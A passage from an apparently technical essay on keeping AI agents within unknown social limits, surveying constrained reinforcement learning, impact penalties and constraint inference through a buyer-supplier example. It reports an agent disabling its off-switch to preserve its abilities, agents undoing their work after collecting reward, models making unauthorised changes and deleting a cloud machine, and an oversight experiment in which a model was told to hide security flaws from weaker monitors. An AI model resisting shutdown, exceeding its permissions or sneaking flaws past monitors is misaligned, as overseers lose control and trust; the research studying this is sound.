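| Cap in every run | Total cost is at most d whatever happens | A known limit on something the agent can measure, such as a clause in a contract |
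| Budget in the state | The same cap, with the remaining allowance visible to the agent | Tolerance that conduct uses up over a season or a year |

The first two forms can rank policies differently. Suppose a supplier complains about a crossing but stays. Under one policy, nine years in ten have no crossings and the tenth has five. Under another, every second year has one. Both average 0.5 crossings a year, so an expected-cost limit treats them alike, but the chance of a year with any crossing is 10% under the first and 50% under the second. If the supplier holds a grudge after the first offence, the first policy is much better.

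Probability caps are hard to optimise directly. Wachi and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to cap the expected number of crossings instead. The chance of at least one crossing can never exceed that number, so an agent that keeps it below 0.1 also keeps the probability below 10%. This test can be too cautious. It would reject a policy that crosses the threshold five times in one year out of every ten and never in the others, because the expected number is 0.5 per year, even though the policy meets a 10% annual cap exactly.

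When a crossing ends the relationship, though, there can be at most one. The expected number of crossings then equals the probability of a crossing, so the ordinary CMDP already caps that probability. This holds only if there is no discounting and the cap covers the whole period. A 1% cap on each month would allow an 11.4% risk over a year.

A cap that must hold in every run is useless for limiting crossings of an unknown threshold. If the agent thinks θ could be anywhere between 0 and 1, only a discount of zero is certain not to cross it. Such a cap works when it applies to the agent's own measurable conduct. For instance, a designer could require that the discounts in any one year total no more than 2.4 months of list-price revenue, but would still have to determine whether that total is low enough.

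### Tolerance as a budget

To keep an agent within a patience budget, the designer can give it a running balance, a method that Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Sauté RL*. The balance z starts at d, and after each step the agent updates it by

z′ = (z − C) / γ_c,

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 1 this is plain subtraction. While z is at least zero, the agent collects its usual reward. Once z falls below zero, it receives a large penalty at every step instead. Because the balance is part of the state, the policy can depend on how much allowance is left.

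Suppose the supplier tolerates three rush orders a year. The agent starts January with z = 3, and each rush order lowers z by 1. In October, an agent with z = 1 can learn to save its last rush order for the Christmas peak, while an agent with z = 3 can use one immediately. An agent that isn't given z has to treat both situations the same way.

Sootla and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks. In one, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright without spending too long near a forbidden angle. Across five random starts with 100 test runs each, three standard algorithms with the balance added kept every run within the limit, while Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms broke it in some runs. In a double-pendulum task, the Lagrangian agent's average was misleading, because the agent met its limit on average by being careful from some starting positions and reckless from others.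 When the researchers took the balance out of the state but kept the penalty, the agent became too cautious, left part of its allowance unused and did worse at the task.

The guarantee is exact only if the penalty is infinite, which no computer can train with. On harder robot navigation tasks, a few runs still went over the limit. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a cap on every run can be too restrictive for some applications.

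One of their results is especially useful when the limit is uncertain. They trained a policy on starting balances drawn at random between 5 and 100, then tested it with balances of 40, 60 and 80. The policy stayed within each balance without further training. A designer could therefore train one agent for many levels of tolerance and lower its starting balance when a less patient sales director takes over.

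Real patience often recovers, and the formula for z can represent one kind of recovery. Dividing by a γ_c below 1 makes the remaining balance grow, as savings earn interest. With γ_c = 0.9 and a balance of 1, the agent can use 0.1 every month forever. But a balance close to zero recovers very slowly, and a negative balance never recovers.

Yu and colleagues use a more lenient tally, which rises when the agent breaks its requirement and falls when it does better than required, so good conduct can offset an earlier violation. The penalty per unit of violation increases with the tally but eventually levels off, which makes the learning problem easier to analyse. They prove that over T steps the total violation grows only about as fast as the square root of T, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero.

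This kind of tally suits a counterparty that judges a relationship by its long-run average. But it lets the agent build up credit, and violations carry no penalty until that credit is used up. After years of modest requests, an agent could make a series of outrageous ones. Few suppliers would excuse those because of the earlier restraint, so a designer who uses such a tally should cap the credit.

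### How much experience the agent needs

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many episodes an agent needs to learn a good policy under a constraint. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a year of dealing with a supplier. If the final policy may break the limit slightly, the number is about

SAH³ / ε².

If the final policy may not break it at all, the number is about

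SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²).

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The agent's total reward may fall short of the best possible by up to ε, and in the first case its expected cost may also exceed the limit by up to ε. The symbol ζ is the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest policy. "About" means the formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

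The first formula matches the known minimum for learning without any constraint, so a limit that the agent may slightly exceed adds almost no difficulty. A strict limit requires many more episodes. In a small problem with 10 states, 5 actions, 12 monthly steps and ε = 1, the first formula gives 86,400 episodes. If the limit is 0.1 and the safest policy has a cost of 0, then ζ = 0.1 and the second formula gives about 1.2 billion, which is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², or 14,400. A designer who sets a very low d leaves little room between the safest policy and the limit, which makes learning much slower.

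Even the smaller number amounts to 86,400 years with one supplier. These are worst-case guarantees that assume the agent starts with no knowledge of how its actions change the state. An agent that knows demands are ordered from mild to severe should need far less. Still, an agent can't learn restraint from scratch on the relationship it is supposed to protect.

The strict "no violation" result is also limited to the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, which is a mixture of all the policies it used during learning. The result does not rule out crossings during learning. Wachi and colleagues find that this limitation is typical of methods that limit a cumulative cost. Methods that are also safe during training usually impose a limit on each step.

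*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm tries during training stays within the limit. The agent has to start with a policy that is strictly inside the limit and know that policy's costs. It also observes a cost after every step. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its costs, the agent can estimate them cautiously. If the designer knows neither, the agent has to find a safe policy by trial, and the total violation then does not grow with further training. That violation may still be enough to lose a supplier that leaves the first time the limit is crossed.

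An agent can stay within an expected-cost limit and still cross the counterparty's threshold. Suppose the limit allows a 10% risk of crossing per episode, and every policy the agent tries carries that risk. The agent has zero violations by this definition, but after 20 episodes there is an 88% chance that it has crossed at least once. For a single relationship, the designer should limit the total risk across training and deployment.

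### What a social limit does not supply

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without some prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe if actions could have any consequence. Their algorithm starts from a rough model of the world and at least one policy that is safe under every version of that model. It then samples plausible worlds and accepts only policies that meet the safety limit in all of them.

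A buyer's agent usually has a safe policy to start from. If the threshold is fixed, it can repeat the demand of 0.3 that the supplier has already accepted. Raising the demand safely is harder. If the agent applied the sampling idea to θ itself, it would draw 100 plausible values between 0.3 and 1 and demand no more than the lowest. On average the lowest would be about 0.307, so the agent would barely raise its demand.

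The larger difficulty is that all of these methods assume a known limit d and a cost that the agent knows or can observe. A robot can measure its distance from a wall with sensors, but an agent dealing with a supplier that hasn't stated its limit has no measurement of either the limit or the cost. At best, the agent sees the supplier reply more slowly, which might mean that the supplier is irritated or just busy.

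The designer can fill the first gap by counting crossings and choosing an acceptable risk. Filling the second then depends on F, the agent's beliefs about where θ lies. If the agent initially considered all values from 0 to 1 equally likely and the supplier has since accepted 0.3, the chance that a new demand y crosses θ is (y − 0.3) / 0.7. With an acceptable risk of d = 0.1, the agent can raise its demand to 0.37 and keep it there. A new risk allowance of 0.1 every year would let the agent keep raising its demand, which is a form of ratcheting.

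This calculation is only as accurate as F. In the earlier example, where a precedent creates a 40% chance that θ is exactly 0.3, a demand of 0.37 has a 54% chance of ending the relationship even after the supplier has accepted 0.3. An agent trained on the even spread would make that demand and still satisfy its 10% constraint as written. The algorithm can't correct the mistake because it calculates every risk from the same F, so the designer has to find better evidence about the supplier, such as records of what it has punished.

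## Penalising side effects when the limit is unknown

A designer who doesn't know what the counterparty minds can't write a constraint against it. One fallback is to make the agent change as little as possible beyond what its task requires. An agent buying from a supplier would then leave the supplier's delivery schedule, payment dates and other customers alone without being told to. An agent that changes little should stay within most limits, including those nobody thought of.

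The idea comes from research on side effects, the harm an agent does because its reward leaves something out. A robot that earns reward only for carrying a box across a room quickly will break a vase that stands in its way. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot may then knock over a lamp. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a general impact penalty instead, which changes the agent's reward at every step to

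reward − λ × d(s, s′).

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state it is compared with, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages side effects but doesn't forbid them, so an agent will still cause them if the reward for its task outweighs the penalty.

There is some reason to expect this to work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the approach assumes people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change will probably make things worse. The same applies to a business relationship, because the supplier has already accepted the present terms, while any new terms are untested.

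### Measuring how much has changed

The simplest measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so the agent pays the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

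The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. If the agent can't get from s to x, reach(s, x) is 0. Otherwise it is γᵣᴺ, where N is the number of steps in the fastest route and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If chance affects the route, reach(s, x) is the average of γᵣᴺ. Because of the maximum with 0, the agent is penalised for making states less reachable but not rewarded for making them more reachable.

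For example, two vases can be in four states, since each is either intact or broken. With γᵣ = 1 and both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. Breaking one vase leaves two states reachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both leaves one, so the penalty is 0.75.

The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a short list of auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't pursuing but could. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve those goals:

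penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. ∅ means doing nothing. Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a share of everything the agent could otherwise achieve.

Suppose the buyer's agent can place an ordinary order or a bulk order, and the designer has chosen three auxiliary goals. The numbers are invented.

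| | Do nothing | Ordinary order | Bulk order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q for getting urgent parts | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Q for free warehouse space | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Q for cash in the bank | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Penalty ÷ scale of 20 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Task reward | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

At λ = 1, the ordinary order is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the bulk order is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the agent places the ordinary one. It would choose the bulk order if λ were below about 0.67 and do nothing if λ were above 3.

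Turner and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, and in another without bumping into a person. They generated the auxiliary goals at random, so the goals carried no information about crates or people, yet as few as five were enough. Their explanation is that most goals depend on the same things, so an action that ruins one tends to ruin many. This result is encouraging for a designer who doesn't know what matters, but the harms in these tests were all physical.

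The method also penalises an agent for becoming more able to achieve its auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues included this penalty because an agent that expects to be switched off can preserve its abilities by disabling the switch. In their test, an agent penalised only for losing ability disabled the switch. Penalising gains should also discourage a buyer's agent from gaining power over the supplier, for example by securing exclusive rights to its output, because such power would help with many goals. The disadvantage is that the method also penalises harmless improvements.

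### Choosing the baseline

Early work tried three baselines, and each had its own problem.

| Baseline | What the penalty compares the present with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Interference: the agent blocks changes that others make |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the agent undoes its own work after collecting the reward |
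| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action | The comparison misses delayed effects unless the agent also simulates the future |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated interference in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. Taking the dish off the belt doesn't get the agent there any faster. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, on a scale where 1 means always leaving the sushi alone and 0 means taking it. An agent trained with the relative reachability penalty and the starting-state baseline scored 0, because the penalty counted the customer's meal as a change to the world. A buyer's agent with this baseline might try to stop the supplier from discontinuing a product or replacing its sales director, which few suppliers would tolerate.

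In an experiment on offsetting, a vase on a conveyor belt would break on reaching the end, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, in which the vase breaks, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back. Similarly, an agent that earned a reward for renewing an expiring contract might cancel it the next day.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. It penalises each action once, when the agent takes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing the action later. But suppose the agent gives the supplier 90 days' notice. The contract is still in force the next day, so the penalty is zero, and by the time the contract ends, the baseline already includes its ending. To catch this delayed effect, the penalty can compare two simulations in which the agent does nothing from then on, one with the notice and one without.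 With this addition, attainable utility preservation passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, while every variant that changed one of the design choices failed at least one.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that the simulation doesn't fix. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper recommends going back to a baseline that runs from the start, and proves that in a deterministic environment its version gives the agent no incentive to interfere.

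That brings back offsetting, which Lindner and colleagues note is sometimes good (closing the door) and sometimes bad (putting the vase back). They think the agent should be free to undo the means it used but not the results of the task, and that a causal model of the task could be used to distinguish the two. They describe this as an open problem, especially for tasks with no clear end.

They also object that doing nothing is not always safe. For example, a driver who does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reply that the baseline represents what happens by default, and the agent isn't responsible for bad outcomes that it didn't cause. This is reasonable when the wind knocks over a vase, but much less so when the agent is dealing with a counterparty. A supplier whose invoices go unpaid will blame the buyer, even if the buyer's software counts non-payment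 as inaction. For an existing relationship, a better baseline is to continue the practice that the supplier has already accepted, including paying on time.

### Counting the counterparty's losses

All these penalties measure the agent's own abilities. A supplier cares about its own prospects, and the two can differ widely. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore reward the agent for the state in which it leaves others. When the agent finishes its task in state s, it receives an additional

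c × γ × Σ P(V) × V(s).

Each V is a guess at what someone else can expect to gain from state s onwards, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The caring coefficient c sets how much the agent cares about others, and at c = 0 it ignores them.

In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a factory that had only one key. A selfish agent kept the key and scored −24, while the other agent, unable to finish, scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the other's by 90, so the first agent returned it once c exceeded 1/90. With c above 1, the first agent also let the other use the key first, which lowered its own score by 8 points and raised the other's by 8.

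One variant of the method uses only the worst of the guesses, which suits a buyer that fears one especially touchy supplier. Another penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gives no credit for leaving them better off. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version based on what other people are still able to do. For example, a robot cook in a shared kitchen would leave some milk for the next student.

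Of the impact penalties, this one comes closest to the counterparty's point of view, but it still doesn't identify θ. A discount of x gains the buyer x and costs the supplier x, so if the agent weights the supplier's loss by c, the discount is worth (1 − c)x to it. The agent therefore asks for free parts when c is below 1 and for no discount when c is above 1. To choose a discount in between, it would need to know that the harm to the supplier grows faster than the discount, or at what point the supplier would leave.

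Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how to get realistic guesses about other people's prospects, and that people's gains and losses may not be on comparable scales. An earlier method, in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), needs no such guesses because it assumes that others get some of the same rewards as the agent. That assumption works for two robots that are both penalised for collisions, but it fails in a negotiation, because a buying agent that imagined itself in the supplier's place would still favour lower prices.

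### Setting the strength of the penalty

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range of λ can be so narrow that one step down takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In the ordering example, a designer who lowered λ from 3.5 to 0.5 would see the agent switch from no order to the bulk order, without finding out that it could place an ordinary one.

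The problem is worse where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Any order the buyer places might change the supplier's production plan, its hiring and its other customers' delivery dates. If the penalty counts all of this, the agent does nothing unless λ is so low that it permits real harm. A more capable agent will be more affected because it foresees more of the consequences. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing two exact futures. Much of what looks like an effect of the order would then cancel out.

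Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent is working. The agent proposes several actions and scores each by its usefulness, U. A group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, also score each action, and the penalty Δ is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for a safe baseline action. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ. Someone then observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and the system updates λ:

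new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α).

The designer chooses α, the acceptable rate of harm, and the step size η. The rule closely resembles the one for updating a Lagrange multiplier. Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is the strength at which the agent always takes the baseline action. With λ̄ − λ₀ = 3, η = 0.3 and T = 300, harm can exceed the target rate by at most 3.7 percentage points. The proof requires no assumption about how situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary picks them.

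The experiment used 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, with low, medium and high effort, and half the time the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the patches after seeing four random files from the project. The low-effort patch was the baseline. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated share of issues that a random mixture of the first and last policies would solve at the same rate of flawed patches.

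| Policy | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved | Solved by a random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but the overseers barely helped it pick the right patches. At each of these settings, it solved only one to three more of the 300 issues than random mixing would have. It did find the right proportions by itself, whereas a designer mixing at random would need to know the 55% figure beforehand.

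The overseers seem to have been more useful in text adventure games that score players for unethical acts. In one game, a target of 10% cut the rate of violations from 30.0% to 8.2%. The average reward fell from 435 to 332, compared with about 301 for a random mixture with the same violation rate, although rewards varied a lot between runs.

Adjusting λ also helps when conditions change. Overman and Bayati built a gridworld in which the agent crossed land with many animals in summer and few in winter. An agent with λ fixed at 0.2 did more harm in summer than one that adjusted λ, and in winter it once stood still for 33 steps. Over longer runs in which both agents caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, the adaptive agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one earned 62.

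For a single supplier, this method has a serious flaw. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, each month without a crossing lowers λ by 0.015, and a crossing raises it by 0.285. The agent therefore takes more and more risk until it crosses the limit, and if that first crossing can't be undone, the correction comes too late. With α = 0, λ can only rise, so the designer must again guess its starting value. Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The method suits a newsletter better, because the publisher can count the readers who leave.

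### Small acts that give great offence

Penalising side effects as a fallback assumes that the counterparty will object more to acts that change more. That may not hold, since Spain accepted the large loss of Florida without a war, while India fought over a small loss in Kashmir.

Small acts can offend because of what they lead the other side to believe. In Maass's model of salami tactics, an act that takes almost nothing still lowers the threshold if it convinces the rival that more is coming. In *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith extended an existing penalty so that, in certain cases, it avoids some side effects on what others know or believe. They regard the general problem as unsolved.

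Suppose the buyer's agent asks the supplier's main rival for a quote and copies the supplier in. It expects this to save 0.1, and its own abilities change by only 1% of the scale. Attainable utility preservation will stop the message only if λ is above 10. The bulk order, which most suppliers would be delighted to receive, is better than doing nothing only if λ is below 1.25. So no value of λ allows the order while stopping the insulting message.

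Lindner and colleagues make the same point using the example of a chemical plant. If the penalty depends on the mass of waste, the agent will prefer a reaction that gives off a little poison to one that gives off a lot of oxygen. The agent will still release the poison if λ is lowered, and will shut the plant down if λ is raised far enough.

An insult does raise the penalty if the agent foresees the reaction. For example, if the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the message will make the supplier leave, the value for getting urgent parts might drop from 10 to 5, for a penalty of 0.25 on the same scale. But that prediction requires a good estimate of F, which the penalty can't provide, and the designer chose an impact penalty because they lacked one.

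Another reply is to choose measures that reflect what people value. In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent can take a shortcut through someone's flower garden. The trespass is brief, but the owner loses 20 points, and an agent that gives that loss even moderate weight takes the longer route. This works because the researchers wrote the 20 points into the example. Lindner and colleagues accept that penalties can include such values, but point out that the designer must then specify what matters to other people, which is the task the penalty was meant to avoid.

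### Where the penalty is worth its cost

In a negotiation over price, demanding a discount is the task itself. An impact penalty strong enough to limit the discount would counteract the reward the designer chose, and it would not indicate where the agent should stop. Impact penalties are better suited to the agent's other actions in pursuit of its goal, particularly when a less harmful way to reach the goal exists and the harm would be hard to undo.

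AI agents often cause harm of this kind. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found that they made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 12.8% even in runs where the agent achieved its goal. The benchmark judges a change by whether the user authorised it, regardless of its size, which is closer to how a counterparty would judge it. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 had access to Microsoft's Azure cloud service and deleted a virtual machine by mistake, which is irreversible. A penalty on lost options would count heavily against such a deletion, but only if the agent foresaw what the command would do.

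Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask a person for feedback, instead of only deducting it from the reward. False alarms would then do much less harm, because the buyer's agent would only hold the bulk order for a few minutes while someone in purchasing approved it. The value of λ would no longer have to be exactly right, but the agent would still send the message that copied in the supplier, because that message's measured impact is close to zero.

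## Learning the limit from past conduct and punishments

An impact penalty can't stop the insulting message because it contains no information about what the supplier minds. The supplier's other customers may know. If none of them ever copies the supplier in on a request to a rival, even though doing so would probably save them money, they may be avoiding something the supplier punishes. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning algorithms use this reasoning to infer the limits people were obeying from the rewards they were pursuing and records of what they did.

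*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with an agent looking for the shortest path across a grid. With no limits, the agent goes straight to the goal. The expert in the records took a detour, so the program marks part of the direct route as forbidden and looks for the shortest path that remains. It keeps marking regions and searching again until its path matches the expert's.

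### A worked example with prices

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the limit that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. They assume that people usually pick better-paid options but sometimes pick worse ones, so that the probability of a choice with reward R is proportional to eᴿ. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains where this formula comes from: it describes the most random behaviour that still matches the averages in the records. A limit C removes some options, and the others share the probability:

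P(choice | C) = eᴿ / Z(C).

Here Z(C) is the sum of eᴿ over every option that C allows. A smaller Z(C) makes each recorded choice more probable. The best limit therefore makes Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding any recorded choice.

Suppose a purchasing consortium shares the terms of 20 of the supplier's contracts, all held by customers who have a good relationship with the supplier. A customer's reward is 10 times the discount, so each additional 10 percentage points of discount makes the customer about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option.

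| Terms | R | eᴿ | Expected contracts if there were no limit | Actual contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% above list price | −1 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0 |
| List price | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10% off | 1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 20% off | 2 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 30% off | 3 | 20.1 | 1.7 | 12 |
| 40% off | 4 | 54.6 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 50% off | 5 | 148.4 | 12.7 | 0 |

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one restriction at a time:

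1. With no limit, Z is 234.6. Of the options that nobody took, 50% off makes up the largest share of Z (63%), so the algorithm forbids it. Z falls to 86.2.
2. Now 40% off makes up 63% of what is left. The algorithm forbids it, and Z falls to 31.6.
3. The only unused option left is paying 10% above the list price, which makes up about 1% of Z. Forbidding it would hardly improve the fit, so the algorithm stops.

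The improvement at each step is ln(Z before / Z after), which comes to 1.00, 1.00 and 0.01. Scobee and Sastry stopped when it fell below 0.1. Nobody paid more than the list price and nobody got 50% off, but only the lack of 50% discounts is evidence of a limit, because no customer wants to pay extra. For a similar reason, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left when they tested it on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated journeys. That move led away from the goal, so travellers would hardly ever have chosen it even if it had been allowed.

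Without a stopping rule, the best-fitting limit would forbid everything that nobody happened to do. Even with one, the program sometimes forbids things that are allowed. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, the program found the middle of the obstacle but also marked three squares of open floor as forbidden.

The method also requires records without any violations. If one of the 20 customers had obtained 40% off, the method would have assigned zero probability to a ban on 40% discounts, even if all the others had stayed below 40%.

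### What the records leave open

The price example assumes that customers want every discount they can get. Suppose the supplier uses cheaper materials for orders discounted by more than 30%. Customers would then stop at 30% even if the supplier would have given them 50% off. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and limits can explain the same behaviour. Most methods therefore assume that the rewards are known and look for the smallest set of limits that fits. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if the program has to infer the rewards too, and they can take any form, its answer does not carry over to even slightly different environments with arbitrary new limits.

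Scobee and Sastry dealt with this by first recording people crossing the empty floor, which showed what they wanted when nothing was in the way. A buyer could similarly look at the discounts the same customers demand from suppliers they could do without.

Caution causes a second problem. Most methods assume that the people in the records knew the limit and went right up to it, but the supplier's other customers don't know θ either. A customer that thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and plans to make the same demand every month, does best by asking for 0.5, and it will do so whether θ is 0.6 or 0.9. A program that studied such customers would learn what they believed about the supplier, which may tolerate more than they thought.

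*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) gives an example of how imperfect demonstrations distort an estimate. Two simulated robots each had to stay on one side of a line at −3, and a program estimated the line's position using a single demonstration from each. It estimated −2.98 for one robot. For the other, whose demonstration was further from optimal, it estimated −2.05, which would have kept the robot almost a whole unit further back than necessary.

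The third problem is that a limit learned from one actor's conduct may apply only to that actor. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) considers a program that learns from the records of a driver who avoids trees. The paper proves that the program learns every position and speed from which that driver could no longer avoid a tree, not just where the trees are. A safe driver never enters those states, so the records are consistent with both "don't hit the tree" and "don't get into a position where you will hit it".

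The difference matters when someone else uses the result. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. A lorry that brakes half as hard needs 20 metres, so it would start braking too late if it relied on the limit inferred from the car. Similarly, a customer that reviews its orders daily can withdraw an excessive demand before the supplier's managers see it, but one that reviews them monthly can't.

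A social limit can also depend on the actor. A customer that buys half the supplier's output can probably demand more than one that buys 2%. Before using another customer's record, the designer should ask whether the supplier would treat both customers alike.

### Recent methods

Many earlier methods learn by trying forbidden actions, or need records from people who did. Zhang and colleagues use only records of an expert's safe behaviour. Their program first uses the records to learn a model of how actions change the world. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results with the model. If a variation would have brought a higher reward than the expert received, the program treats it as probably forbidden. They prove that this inference is correct when the expert's behaviour was the best possible within the limit and the predictions are exact. In that case,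 a variation with a higher reward must break the limit somewhere, or the expert would have chosen it.

The method was tested in four simulated mazes with hidden forbidden areas. The table gives the share of time steps the agent spent in those areas. The comparison method also had access to records that might contain violations.

| Maze | Earlier method (ICSDICE) | Zhang and colleagues | Planner that knew the limit |
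|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.174 | 0.042 | 0.018 |
| Wide | 0.200 | 0.085 | 0.032 |
| Disk | 0.140 | 0.080 | 0.000 |
| Zigzag | 0.209 | 0.093 | 0.060 |

In all four mazes, the earlier method earned more reward than the planner that knew the limit, presumably by taking shortcuts through forbidden areas. On five robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97%.

The proof assumes that the expert considered the alternative. If customers have never thought of asking for free delivery, the method will wrongly treat it as forbidden by the supplier. This mistake makes the agent too restrained, which is safer than making it not restrained enough. Errors in the predicted reward can cause either problem.

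*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns from demonstrations without trying to identify the limit. It estimates how closely each situation resembles those in the demonstrations. In unfamiliar situations, it discourages reward estimates higher than what the agent would get in the most similar familiar one. This makes the agent less likely to take unexplored shortcuts.

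They collected 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks from people using a keyboard. The people never violated the safety limits.

| Task | Cost, agent with no constraint | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals past hazards | 49.2 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
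| Push a box | 245.4 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced safety violations by 30% to 92%, but its agent still broke the limits on every task, even though it was trained on the behavior of people with a perfect safety record. It also earned a negative reward on two of the tasks. A rival method, VICRL, was safer on three tasks, including the button task, where its reward was even lower, at −14.1. Both methods did well on the circling task. Its only constraint is a simple boundary, so it is the closest of the four tasks to a single limit on discounts.

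### Learning from comparisons

Sometimes there are no records of expert behavior, but people can say which of two past episodes was worse. For example, purchasing staff could compare two years of dealings with a supplier and also label each year as acceptable or not. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studies how to learn a limit from this kind of data.

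The usual approach is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each episode a cost Ĉ and assumes that a person will judge episode 1 safer than episode 2 with probability

σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

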